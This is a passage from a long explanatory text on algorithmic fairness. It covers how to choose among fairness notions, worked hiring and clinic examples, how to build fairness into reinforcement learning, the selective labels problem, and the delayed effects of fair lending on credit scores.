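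The city of Amsterdam nonetheless uses the tree to select its fairness definitions, after listing the groups and harms at stake, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, an interactive version from Carnegie Mellon University, Cheng tells users who can't answer a question to follow both branches and pick the result they like better. This advice openly acknowledges the difficulty, but users who follow it are choosing the notion by preference.

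### Whether the good is a basic right

Gajane and colleagues propose a much simpler test. For basic rights, such as affordable housing, essential health care and basic education, they favour removing disparities and providing the benefit to everyone. Where a domain requires qualifications that are unevenly spread, they accept a more relaxed standard, combined with separate efforts to help more people gain those qualifications.

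The test is a reasonable guide to how hard a system should work to reduce disparities, but it doesn't show which fairness notion to use. A housing office that houses 5% of every group satisfies demographic parity but leaves nearly everyone without a home. The test is also somewhat at odds with the advice to follow the evidence on discrimination, because it allows a more relaxed standard for hiring, where correspondence experiments have found stronger racial discrimination than in housing.

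### What people deserve

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, derive fairness notions from economic models of equality of opportunity. These models split everything that affects a person's result into circumstance, for which he or she isn't accountable, and effort. "Effort" is shorthand here for every factor that can justify inequality, which may include talent. Opportunity is equal if people with the same effort e face the same distribution F of results u, whatever their circumstances c and c′:

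F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

To apply this to a decision system, Heidari and colleagues define the result as u = a − d, where a is the benefit a person gets and d is the benefit they deserve. Suppose the benefit is a job, and people deserve one exactly when they are labeled "qualified". For a qualified person, u is 0 if the firm hires them and −1 if it doesn't. Qualified people in both groups face the same distribution of u only if the firm hires them at the same rate. The same reasoning applies to unqualified people, and the two conditions together are equalized odds. If we assume instead that everybody deserves the job equally, the label no longer matters and the condition becomes demographic parity.

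Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, turned this approach into three questions. What is the benefit? Which groups should we compare? And what, if anything, justifies giving some people more? They also extended it to further notions:

| Benefit | What justifies getting more of it | Notion |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable decision | Nothing | Demographic parity |
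| Favourable decision | Legitimate factors, such as a licence | Conditional statistical parity |
| Favourable decision | The label | Equalized odds |
| Favourable decision | The label, with only the qualified having a claim | Equal opportunity |
| The outcome itself | The prediction | Predictive parity, for both acceptances and rejections |

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the last row with students who must wait a year if they fail an exam, and who use a program's forecast to decide when to take it. The benefit is passing, and the forecast reflects how each student has studied. Students forecast to pass should then be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

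This notion uses a more generous idea of effort, which measures people against others in their own group. Suppose Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. If we compare absolute effort, Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob. She should have the same prospects as Ben if we compare ranks instead, because she is the more educated of the two women and he is the more educated of the two men.

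The approach is valuable because it exposes the moral assumption behind each formula. Heidari and colleagues conclude that conflicts between notions are conflicts between assumptions, of which usually at most one is acceptable in a given context. But the assumptions are easy to mix up. To illustrate demographic parity, they describe an invasive medical examination that benefits people who have a disease and harms people who don't. If half of one group and 30% of another are ill, a perfect system examines those same percentages. Everyone then gets what they deserve but demographic parity fails, so the example supports comparing errors between the groups instead.

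They leave it to experts and the people affected to decide what counts as effort, and expect them to rarely agree. Much of the evidence about a domain bears on this question. A study can show that a college rejected applicants because of their race, but someone must still decide whether an employer may count the missing degree against those applicants.

### Hiring, one step at a time

This example combines the procedures. An American firm has 80 posts and, as before, 100 applicants from each group. The job requires a licence, which 88 applicants from A and 72 from B hold. After unstructured interviews, the firm's assessors label 50 applicants from A and 30 from B as qualified. The firm hires 50 from A and 30 from B, all of them licensed. It is considering nine fairness notions: unawareness, preferred treatment, demographic parity, conditional statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized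 odds, predictive parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness.

The first step is to check each fairness notion against the law. Employers may not use separate cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out preferred treatment. Unawareness is also ruled out, because ignoring race does not defend an employer against a disparate-impact claim. The other seven notions remain options, as long as the firm can meet them without giving applicants with identical files different chances because of their group.

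Next come the labels. Hiring experiments found the largest racial gaps in jobs that leave much to the employer's judgment, so the firm should distrust labels from unstructured interviews. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity drop out. So does individual fairness, since the same interviews would supply the measure of similarity. (Meritocratic and calibrated fairness would fail here as well.)

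Then the firm has to ask where the gap between the groups comes from. If the licence were the only relevant difference, half of the 160 holders would get a post, 44 from A and 36 from B. The licence therefore explains 8 of the 20 percentage points between the groups' hiring rates. Demographic parity would require 40 hires from each group, so licensed applicants from B would have better chances than licensed applicants from A. If the firm considers the licence a legitimate requirement, it should reject demographic parity. It should also reject the usual form of counterfactual fairness, which forbids relying on the licence if group membership affects who can get one, so only conditional statistical parity is left.

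The consequences of errors don't rule out any more fairness notions, because conditional statistical parity doesn't measure errors. They do suggest that the firm should guard against masking by applying the same selection criteria to licensed applicants from both groups.

People's attitudes don't change the answer either. In the experiments on loans, hiring and credit, people generally wanted decisions to reflect relevant information. All three negotiating teams in Glasgow included conditional statistical parity in their compromises.

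### Essential health care

Saleiro and colleagues worked with an HIV clinic that could offer about 10% of its patients extra support to keep them in treatment. Suppose a similar clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, and that 100 patients in A and 200 in B would drop out without extra support. The clinic can support 150 people, and for simplicity we assume it picks only people who would drop out.

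Employment law doesn't cover patients, but suppose the clinic's lawyers also advise a single rule for everyone, which removes preferred treatment. Unawareness goes for a medical reason: a model that ignores ethnicity may predict badly for some ethnic groups. The labels are in much better shape than the firm's, because the clinic records who attends. (This depends on the label. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a system that used past spending to predict patients' future costs, and thereby gave Black patients less help than equally sick white patients.)

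The gap between the groups is now a difference in need. Demographic parity would give each group 75 places, which would reach 75% of those in need in A but only 37.5% in B, so the clinic should reject it. Counterfactual fairness could prevent the clinic from responding to need that stems from a patient's race. Conditional statistical parity becomes redundant because the obvious legitimate factor to condition on is need, which gives equalized odds.

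Missing a patient who needs support is much worse than phoning one who doesn't, which favours equal opportunity over equalized odds and predictive parity. Under equal opportunity, the clinic would support half of those in need in each group, 50 people from A and 100 from B. It could add individual fairness if it finds a good measure of similarity. The attitude surveys also support this choice, since most people dividing goods by need tried to meet everyone's need equally.

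The basic-right test matters most at the end. If the clinic can increase its budget, it should expand the programme. If it can't, and past injustice explains B's greater need, Rodolfa and colleagues suggest making recall proportional to need. B's recall would then be twice A's, with 120 places for B and 30 for A.

### When the labels are reliable

Now suppose the hiring firm gives all 200 applicants a work test, and examiners who don't know anyone's name or group mark it. The results confirm the original labels, 50 qualified people in A and 30 in B. Everything else stays the same:

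| Step | Hiring, doubtful labels | Hiring, reliable labels | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and first checks | Removes unawareness, preferred treatment | Same | Same |
| Labels | Removes equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity, individual fairness | Removes nothing | Removes nothing |
| Source of the gap | Removes demographic parity, counterfactual fairness | Removes these two and conditional statistical parity | Same as reliable hiring |
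| Costs of errors | Removes nothing | Removes equalized odds, predictive parity | Same |
| Attitudes | Removes nothing | Removes nothing | Removes nothing |
| Left | Conditional statistical parity | Equal opportunity, individual fairness | Equal opportunity, individual fairness |

The firm no longer needs the licence as a stand-in for ability, and equal opportunity becomes the main notion. Its existing system now counts as fair because it hires 80% of the qualified people in each group. It counted as unfair under conditional statistical parity because it hires 57% of licence holders from A and 42% from B. An unqualified applicant from B may still object that unqualified applicants from A are hired more often, but Makhlouf and colleagues regard hiring unqualified people as mainly the employer's problem.

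The firm and the clinic arrive at the same notions when their labels are reliable, while two firms in the same industry can arrive at different ones. Hiring is therefore too broad a category for a single notion. The domain matters largely because it affects how good the labels are, what explains the gap and which errors do harm. A firm can change the quality of its labels by testing people differently.

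### Whether the rules work

No published study appears to have tested whether several teams using one of these procedures on the same case would choose the same fairness notion. It also seems that no one has compared outcomes for people under systems designed with and without such a procedure.

Users of the diagram by Makhlouf and colleagues are likely to disagree. The path to predictive parity passes through seven decision points. If 80% of users gave the same answer at each one, independently, two users would agree at all seven only 7% of the time. Actual agreement on a notion would be higher because different paths can lead to the same one, but small disagreements at each point still add up quickly. Wording may also contribute to disagreement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that how people express their objectives affects which measure they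 choose, and that even comparing groups by a ratio instead of a difference can matter.

The nearest thing to a user test is *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard to examine a simulated system that suggests vacancies. The dashboard displayed four fairness measures with explanations, and 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. But the median score on a test of understanding rose only from 40% before they used the dashboard to 43% after. The employees did no better than the job seekers. Participants who already knew fairness measures felt more confident, but their scores were hardly better.

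The dashboard ranked groups for its users, so they could spot the worst-off group without knowing what the measures meant. A decision diagram carries the same risk, since someone can answer every question and still adopt a notion they don't understand. Researchers can also get a measure's meaning wrong. Verheyden and colleagues write that a high "impact ratio" indicates unfairness, although by their own definition a low ratio does.

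The closest evidence on outcomes is a simulation by Heidari and colleagues, who used data on crime in 1,994 American communities. An existing method that equalised errors between white and minority neighbourhoods left the worse-off group with much lower welfare than their own method did. But they invented the formulas for welfare, and their method was designed to maximise welfare as those formulas defined it. The result shows that a badly chosen fairness notion can do harm, but it doesn't show that their framework helps people choose a good one.

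The procedures are still better than choosing a measure by habit. Luo and colleagues report that AI experts sometimes reuse the measure from their previous evaluation, and that nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single measure. A firm that works through the questions at least has to write down what it believes about its labels, which a critic can then check.

### When the sources disagree

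When the law, public attitudes and discrimination studies seem to favour different notions, it helps to check first whether they really conflict. For example, participants in the lending experiments were given repayment rates as facts and wanted shares to follow them. Their answers support rewarding true merit, but don't commit them to trusting a biased record of it. This is compatible with the discrimination studies, which give reasons to doubt recorded merit.

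Other conflicts concern the method more than the goal. Evidence of biased interviews supports hiring more people from group B, but American law forbids adding points to their test scores. The firm can replace the interviews with an anonymous work test, which addresses the bias without adjusting anyone's score. When the law forbids one way of satisfying a fairness notion, a designer should look for another before giving up the notion.

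The three sources also deserve different weight. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish notions that a user must not adopt from those that only call for a warning, and the same distinction applies here. A clear legal prohibition should exclude a notion or a method. Strong evidence of biased labels should exclude the notions that depend on those labels, at least until the firm has better labels. An unfavourable survey should count only as a warning, because answers vary with the wording and a majority can be prejudiced. The firm can still use the survey to choose between notions that are lawful and fit the facts.

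These procedures leave some disagreements unresolved. Suppose training colleges had turned away applicants from B, so fewer people from B hold the licence. Studies can document the barrier, but Americans are politically divided over giving priority to disadvantaged groups in hiring, and the law limits how far an employer may compensate for the barrier. Whether the firm should treat the missing licence as the applicants' own responsibility is a moral question, so the people who run the firm have to decide it. They should publish their reasons along with the system's results under the notions they rejected, so that applicants and regulators can see who the choice disadvantaged and by how much.

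## Writing the chosen notion into a reinforcement learning problem

The firm with reliable labels and the clinic both chose equal opportunity, and the firm with doubtful labels chose conditional statistical parity. Both notions compare rates within one finished batch of decisions. A reinforcement learning system decides on applicants one after another and changes its policy as it learns, so its designers must also decide whose benefit to compare, over what period, how large a gap to tolerate, and how to make the system limit the gap. They also need a way to find out which of the people it turned away were qualified.

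### Equal rates over a sequence of decisions

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, restate demographic parity and equal opportunity for a Markov decision process. They keep two rewards apart. R is the reward to the decision-maker, such as a bank's profit, and the policy maximises it. ρ is the benefit to the person, for example 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal, and the fairness notion compares it between groups. Demographic parity then means:

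(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ρₜ | G = A] = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ρₜ | G = B]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so each side is an approval rate in which earlier decisions count for more.

A policy can satisfy this equation without treating the groups equally at any moment. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a bank grants 50% of all requests from group A. If it grants 30% of the first five requests from each borrower in group B, it can still reach parity by granting 64% of their later ones. A borrower who keeps applying may accept this, but job applicants usually apply once, so the people a firm rejects in the first year gain nothing when it favours their group in the third.

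For equal opportunity, Wen and colleagues apply the same equation only to people who are qualified at the start. A borrower who starts out creditworthy but loses that status after several refusals still counts as qualified. This seems right, because otherwise the bank's own refusals could shrink the group it has to treat fairly. The method works for any set of starting states, so the firm that chose conditional statistical parity could restrict the equation to applicants who hold the licence.

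In some problems no policy satisfies the equation, and in others only randomized policies do. In an example by Wen and colleagues, majority members always receive an average benefit of 0.5, while minority members receive 0 after one action and 1 after the other. The groups are equal only if the policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy without randomness, so a fairness notion can introduce randomness that the decision-maker would otherwise have no reason to use. When the benefit depends only on the decision, as with a loan offer, a fair policy always exists because the bank can give everyone the same chance of an offer.

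Approval rates may also be the wrong thing to equalise. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the groups to have approximately the same expected discounted reward, or return. The paper shows that a difference in returns can come from different rewards for the same state and action, different policies for the two groups, or different amounts of time spent in each state. A bank that applies one rule to everyone removes the difference in policies, but borrowers from B may still do worse because they are more often in states with poor credit. Chi and colleagues therefore train a shared policy that also brings the groups' distributions over states closer together.

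### Merit as long-run value to the firm

Meritocratic fairness needs a different adjustment. In a bandit it compares the immediate rewards of two options. With many states, that would forbid a firm to hire a trainee who contributes little this year and a lot later. Jabbari and colleagues therefore use the long-run action value Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Their condition is:

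if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then π(a | s) ≥ π(a′ | s)

The fairness requirement must hold in every round, with high probability, including while the system is still learning. The concern is that an exception for the learning period could badly mistreat the people whom the system learns on.

An example from the paper's proof shows how much this strict condition can slow learning. In a row of 21 states, moving right leads to the next state, and moving left leads back to the beginning. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give 0.5 or 1. Until the system has visited the last state, it can't determine whether moving right is better, so the condition requires it to choose each direction half the time. It reaches the end only after 20 consecutive moves to the right, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. A system without the condition could get there in 20 steps. Each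 additional state doubles the expected time.

Jabbari and colleagues tried two relaxations. The first lets the system choose a worse action with slightly higher probability than a better one. This helps little, because learning time can still grow exponentially with the number of states. The second lets the system favour a worse action unless it is substantially worse. This removes the exponential growth with the number of states, but learning time still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, this contributes a factor of roughly 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, at γ = 0.9, and 2¹⁰⁰ at γ = 0.99. Firms that care about distant consequences need a γ close to 1, so the factor is largest in the problems for which they have most reason to use reinforcement learning.

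"Merit" here means value to the decision-maker. In Jabbari and colleagues' hiring example, the reward is the effect on the firm's productivity. As in a bandit, the condition does not reduce the firm's reward once the system has finished learning. If biased ratings have lowered the reward for hiring from B, the condition allows the system to prefer A. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* raises a similar objection using the example of card fraud, where more fraud on one continent may not by itself justify checking more of that continent's customers. A firm whose evidence points to biased ratings should compare ρ, the benefit to applicants, rather than Q*, the value to the firm.

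### Penalty, constraint or separate objective

Write R(π) for the decision-maker's expected return under policy π, and Δ(π) for the gap between the groups under the chosen notion. The designers can subtract the gap from the reward, put a limit on it, or treat it as a goal of its own:

- Penalty: maximise R(π) − λΔ(π)
- Constraint: maximise R(π) subject to Δ(π) ≤ ε
- Separate objective: find every policy for which no other policy has both a higher R and a lower Δ, or improves one without worsening the other

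The loan simulation by Wen and colleagues can show how these differ in practice. Each simulated borrower has a fixed chance of repaying, which the bank estimates from past repayments and defaults. A refusal makes the borrower look slightly worse, because people who can't get a loan may turn to more expensive ones. The starting distributions came from real credit scores, with white borrowers as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers as the minority. The bank began with more information about the majority. Wen and colleagues compared four policies, allowing a gap of up to ten percentage points. The last column below adds the penalty weights at which each policy would score best.

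| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in approval rates | Wins if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no constraint | 10.43 | 42 points | below 0.07 |
| Constraint that ignores how decisions change borrowers | 10.41 | 14 points | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Constraint that allows for those changes | 10.40 | 10 points | 0.25 to 4 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 points | above 4 |

A constraint is the easiest of the three to explain to a regulator, since "no more than ten points" describes a result. A penalty of λ = 0.3 leads to the same policy here, but nobody could tell that from the number. Reuel and Ma similarly object that when fairness measures are built into the reward, the programmer can't precisely control how fair the outcome will be. Penalties can also miss reasonable compromises. A constraint of five points would select a fifth policy with a reward of 10.15 and a gap of five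 points, but no penalty would, because that policy beats the third only when λ is above 5 and loses to the fourth when λ is above 3.

Penalties remain popular because the designer can change the reward and train as usual, without a special algorithm. Reuel and Ma report that in systems with several agents, researchers often go further and penalise each agent for its own distance from the average, (uᵢ − ū)²/ū², since the overall inequality depends on all the agents' combined actions. A welfare function serves a similar purpose when the system divides goods.

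Constraints are harder to compute. If the bank knows how its decisions change borrowers and there are finitely many states, Wen and colleagues can find the best fair policy exactly. Instead of searching over policies, they search over x(s, a), the discounted share of time in which the system is in state s and takes action a. Both the reward and the fairness condition are simple weighted sums of these shares, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The policy follows from the solution:

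π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

This assumes that nobody's group changes over time. For larger problems, the method samples many policies, discards those with too large a gap, and moves towards the best of the rest. It may settle on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. It also has to aim for a smaller gap than the permitted one, because it can only estimate the gap from samples.

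In the simulation, requiring demographic parity within ten points reduced the bank's reward by only about 0.3%, and requiring equal opportunity within ten points did not visibly reduce it. Ignoring race did not reduce the reward either, but it left a gap of 37 points among qualified borrowers. Wen and colleagues chose several parameters by hand, including the harm a refusal does, so the order of the policies is more reliable than the size of the differences.

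Keeping within the limit from the first applicant onwards would require far more data. Wen and colleagues propose that a bank which doesn't yet know how its decisions affect borrowers should begin by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, and switch to a better policy once it has enough data. Their worst-case formula for how much is enough requires more than 100 billion borrowers, even with only ten states, two actions, five decisions per borrower, a permitted gap of ten points and 95% confidence. In practice a lender would switch much earlier and accept that the guarantee no longer holds.

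### Several notions at once

FAReL takes the third route and treats each fairness notion as a separate objective. It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process and adds a feedback signal, which can indicate after a decision whether it was correct. The signal may arrive late or only for some people. The system stores each state, action, reward and feedback signal in a history, and calculates every notion from that history as a number that is 0 at best and negative otherwise. For demographic parity the formula is:

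F = −|P(hired | G = A) − P(hired | G = B)|

The hiring system from the earlier example, which hires 50% of A and 30% of B, scores −0.20 on statistical parity. It scores 0 on equal opportunity and predictive parity, and −0.11 on equal false positive rates. It scores −0.08 on equal accuracy because its decisions are right for 80% of A and 88% of B. FAReL adds two measures of individual fairness. One compares every pair of people, and the other compares each decision with the decisions about the five most similar people.

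Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of applicants. A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs. FAReL therefore uses a sliding window that contains only the most recent decisions. The length of this window is part of the fairness notion, although people rarely discuss it. If a firm hires 60% of group A and 20% of group B in one year and the reverse in the next, it satisfies demographic parity over the two years but misses it by 40 percentage points in each. With a long window, the agent may also accept or reject new applicants to offset earlier decisions. FAReL can instead give older decisions less weight and drop them once they barely affect the result.

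The paper tests the framework in two simulations, each with 10 runs of 500,000 steps. In the hiring simulation, the system builds a team of 100 from up to 1,000 applicants. The simulator generates these applicants from official statistics on the Belgian population. The system hires or rejects them one at a time and has to treat men and women fairly. Each applicant has a score between −1 and 1 for how much they would improve the company, and hiring is the correct decision if the score is at least 0.5. In the fraud simulation, the system handles up to 1,000 card payments a week and decides which customers must confirm their identity again. It has to treat customers from two continents fairly.

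FAReL learns many compromises at once by using a neural network that takes the desired result for each objective as an input. A manager can ask for high performance with moderate fairness, or the reverse, and the same network adjusts its decisions. This works only for combinations the network has learned to reach.

In hiring, training for one group notion usually improved the others, and a system trained only for performance already came close to 0 on all of them. That system did worse on individual fairness. A system trained for performance, one group notion and one individual notion achieved high group fairness with a small loss of performance. In fraud detection, performance conflicted with equal opportunity and predictive parity. Policies with nearly the same performance differed widely on these two notions, and those that prioritized performance did worse on predictive parity.

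Base rates probably explain much of this contrast. When two groups are equally qualified, as the fictitious applicants in a correspondence experiment are, the notions agree. The two continents had different rates of fraud, so the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute applies. The size of the difference is unclear, because the paper's overall fraud rate of about 10% is hard to reconcile with the rates of 44% and 73% it gives for the two continents. A designer should be wary of concluding that the choice of notion hardly matters in hiring, because the recorded base rates in a real firm may differ a good deal.

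In further tests, the researchers made 70% of applicants men or cut the share of foreign women to 5%, and in some versions added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for men or for Belgian men. Systems trained for performance, demographic parity and individual fairness together still kept the gaps between men and women small. This suggests that a fairness objective can offset a mild bias in the reward. However, the simulator determined the correct decision for each applicant from the underlying score, so the tests did not cover labels supplied by a biased assessor.

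In fraud detection, the same kind of policy could also look considerably more or less fair to individuals depending on which of three standard distance formulas the researchers used to measure similarity. The choice of formula made little difference in hiring.

### What has to be settled before training

Most reinforcement learning algorithms require objectives to be set before training starts. As FAReL points out, designers can measure other notions later if the system has recorded the necessary information, but they usually can't optimize for them without retraining. Suppose a hospital trains a system for demographic parity, then reads a study showing that need differs between its patient groups. The hospital can calculate how badly the system does on equal opportunity, but it will probably have to retrain the system to improve the result. Siddique and colleagues' method for adjusting a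 trained system is an exception, but it works with welfare functions.

Domain evidence is therefore most valuable before the first training run. If the evidence is still incomplete, the designers can at least record each person's group, the decision, the legitimate factors and any later outcome, so that they can calculate other notions afterwards. Using a separate objective for each plausible notion also keeps more options open than a single penalty does, but this approach is limited because the number of possible compromises grows quickly as objectives are added.

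FAReL goes further than most papers towards the 2022 proposal. Its hiring section cites research on gender stereotypes, age, ethnicity and combinations of these, as well as evidence that structured interviews are more resistant to discrimination. This research supports the paper's concern about gender and nationality, but the paper doesn't appear to use it to choose between demographic parity and equal opportunity. For that choice, it refers readers to the guide by Makhlouf and colleagues, which covers single decisions, whereas FAReL is designed for sequences of decisions. The paper also proposes that stakeholders choose among finished policies after seeing the trade-offs. If equal opportunity lowered performance by 2% and demographic parity by 5%, for example, knowing this would help a manager with a budget, but it wouldn't show whether the firm's labels are good enough for equal opportunity.

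### The outcomes nobody sees

A firm can't compute equal opportunity directly because it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Wen and colleagues include "qualified" in the state, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real personnel department.

The problem can make a system look perfect. If a firm calculates the hiring rate of qualified people from the outcomes it has observed, the result is always 100% in both groups, because it observes outcomes only for the people it hired. Assuming that everyone it rejected was unqualified gives the same result. In the running example, the firm hired 24 qualified people from group B and rejected 70. If it doesn't know whether any of those 70 were qualified, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% (24 of 94) to 100%. For group A the range is 44% to 100%, so the firm can't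 tell which group it treats worse.

To narrow the range, the firm could hire some of the rejected applicants. If it hires 14 of the 70 at random and three prove to be qualified, each of the three stands for five people, because each applicant had a one in five chance of selection. The firm can then estimate that 15 of the 70 are qualified, a technique called inverse propensity weighting. By this estimate, its usual rule would hire 24 of 39 qualified people from B, or 62%. To get the estimate, the firm has hired 11 people who can't do the job, and with a sample of only 14 the result is still very rough. The true figure could plausibly lie between about 40% and 90%.

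### What exploration found in one firm

Exploring is cheaper when the decision is whom to interview, as in the hiring study by Li and colleagues. They used 88,666 applications, according to Gajane and colleagues, and focused on posts in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their supervised model ranked applicants by the predicted chance that the firm would hire them after an interview. The exploring algorithm, a bandit, added a bonus for uncertainty:

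score = predicted chance + uncertainty

An applicant with a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty bonus of three points scores 23%, and loses the interview to someone with a predicted chance of 18% and a bonus of ten points, who scores 28%. If the interview goes badly, the uncertainty about similar applicants shrinks, and so does their bonus. With this bonus, Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of those selected, far more than when recruiters or the supervised model chose.

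Selective labels also affected this study, because Li and colleagues knew the outcome only for applicants whom the firm had interviewed. Among those applicants, people with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired, whereas the recruiters' own preferences had almost no relation to the outcome. Li and colleagues then used inverse propensity weighting to estimate hiring rates for all applicants, and both algorithms still did far better than the recruiters. This estimate is sound only if recruiters did not act on information missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw largely the same résumés and did not meet the applicants.

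The last check did not depend on that assumption. The firm randomly assigned applicants to screeners, some stricter than others. If screeners could recognise hidden talent, the people chosen by strict ones should have done better, but they did not. Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. Those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Performance ratings and promotions, available for a small number of employees, also agreed better with both algorithms than with a model that imitated the recruiters.

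When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the exploring algorithm still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. It chose more Asian and fewer white applicants than the version that used those data. It also selected better candidates than a supervised model with a quota for each group. These results can help a firm choose a method if it wants more diverse interviews but cannot legally explore by group.

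Still, the study does not show that exploration satisfies any particular fairness notion. To check demographic parity, we would need to compare the 24.3% with the share of Black and Hispanic people among the applicants. The algorithm would probably violate meritocratic fairness, since in the numerical example above it chooses the applicant with the lower predicted chance. Jabbari and colleagues note that this kind of optimism often violates their condition, which generally requires equal chances of selection under uncertainty. A researcher who picked meritocratic fairness for its mathematical guarantees might therefore rule out the method that brought in the most people from overlooked groups.

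### Missing labels and wrong labels

Uncertainty about applicants is one of six kinds that Lee and colleagues distinguish. Others include uncertainty about how much existing inequality a lender should correct and about the missing outcomes of people it has refused. More data can reduce some of these uncertainties, but the decision-maker has to judge how much inequality to correct. Lee and colleagues think that better knowledge of the inequalities would help with that judgement.

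One study simulated a lender over ten quarters. The lender knew every applicant's outcome in the first quarter, but afterwards only the outcomes of borrowers it approved. It explored only in the uncertain region between clear approvals and clear refusals. Different versions chose borrowers from this region at random, by their predicted chance of repaying, or from those whose margin of error reached the approval threshold. When the repayment records were biased, all of these versions performed much like a lender that did not explore. This result is less encouraging than the hiring study's, but the two are compatible, because exploration supplies missing labels, and those labels will be biased if the process that produces them is biased.

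In the simulation, a fifth method trained the model to consider the loans it had not made as well as those it had. As the records became more biased, this method produced smaller gaps between groups and higher profits than the others. However, its formula, as printed, gives the lender as much credit for refusing someone who is certain to repay as for lending to that person, while the paper's own definition of utility counts such a refusal as a loss. A bank should not rely on this result until somebody resolves the contradiction.

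Exploration also takes time. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier lending study in which randomized policies overtook the fixed rule only at the fiftieth step. A bank that updated its model every quarter, as their simulated lender does, would take more than twelve years to reach that step.

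## When decisions change the people they are made about

A bank that satisfies equal opportunity this year will face different applicants next year, partly because of its own decisions. Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record, and defaulting damages it. A fairness notion that suits a lending decision when it is made can therefore leave the group it was meant to help worse off later.

### How a fair lender can lower credit scores

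Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. (This is a different Liu from the one behind calibrated fairness.) In their model, each applicant has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. Write ρ for that chance. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at ρ = 80%. The borrower's score rises by 75 points after a repayment and falls by 150 after a default. On average, a loan changes it by:

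75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A loan therefore raises the expected score only if ρ is above two thirds. People whom the bank refuses keep their score. The expected change in a group's average score is the sum of the expected changes for everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. If this is negative, the policy does what Liu and colleagues call "active harm".

Suppose that of every 100 people in group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. A loan changes their expected scores by +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points respectively. A bank that cares only about profit lends to the first 20, which raises B's average score by 10.5 points. If it also lends to the next 20, it loses a little money, but B's average rises by 12 points in total, the largest gain possible. Every further loan lowers the average. After 60 loans the average is back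 where it started, and after 80 it is 12 points lower.

The fairness notion and the group sizes determine how far down this list the bank goes. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in group A have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 20 have a 40% chance. Under demographic parity, the bank chooses the single approval rate for both groups that earns it the most. If B makes up 18% of applicants, profits from A outweigh losses on B, and the best rate is 80%. If B makes up 30%, the losses on B matter more, and the best rate is 40%.

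| Bank's rule | B's share of applicants | Approvals in B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Any | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 18% | 40% | +12 |
| Demographic parity | 30% | 40% | +12 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 80% | −12 |
| Equal opportunity | 10% | 86% | −15.6 |

Liu and colleagues prove that both notions can help the group, harm it or leave its average unchanged. They also prove that a bank interested only in profit never lowers the average, as long as a default is worse for the bank than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from a repayment. Here the bank loses four times what it gains from a repayment, and the borrower loses twice. Equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to B than it would for profit alone, if there is a lot of inequality within B.

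They then applied the model to American credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one loss, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. With a ten-to-one loss, neither lowered it, because the bank was more selective with everyone. The scores and repayment rates were real, but they assumed the score changes of +75 and −150.

Even if B's average falls, whether B is worse off depends on how one weighs the borrowers who repay against those who default. When demographic parity raises approvals in B from 20% to 80%, 60 more people in every 100 get a loan. Of these, 30 repay it and 30 end up with a default on their record.

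Evidence of biased records matters here too. Suppose the people the bank rates at 40% really have a 60% chance of repaying. Approving 80% of B then raises its average by 6 points instead of lowering it by 12. Liu and colleagues likewise find that fairness notions do harm in fewer situations when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group.

### What later simulations added

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same model and credit data to examine whether a fairer policy can also end up better for the bank. The bank minimises a weighted sum of its losses and an unfairness measure. In one version, unfairness is the refusal rate of the group that the bank refuses more often. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, if the weight on fairness was below about 0.19, a larger weight would have left both the bank and the worse-off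 group at least as well off, and one of them better off, once scores had changed. At a weight of about 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

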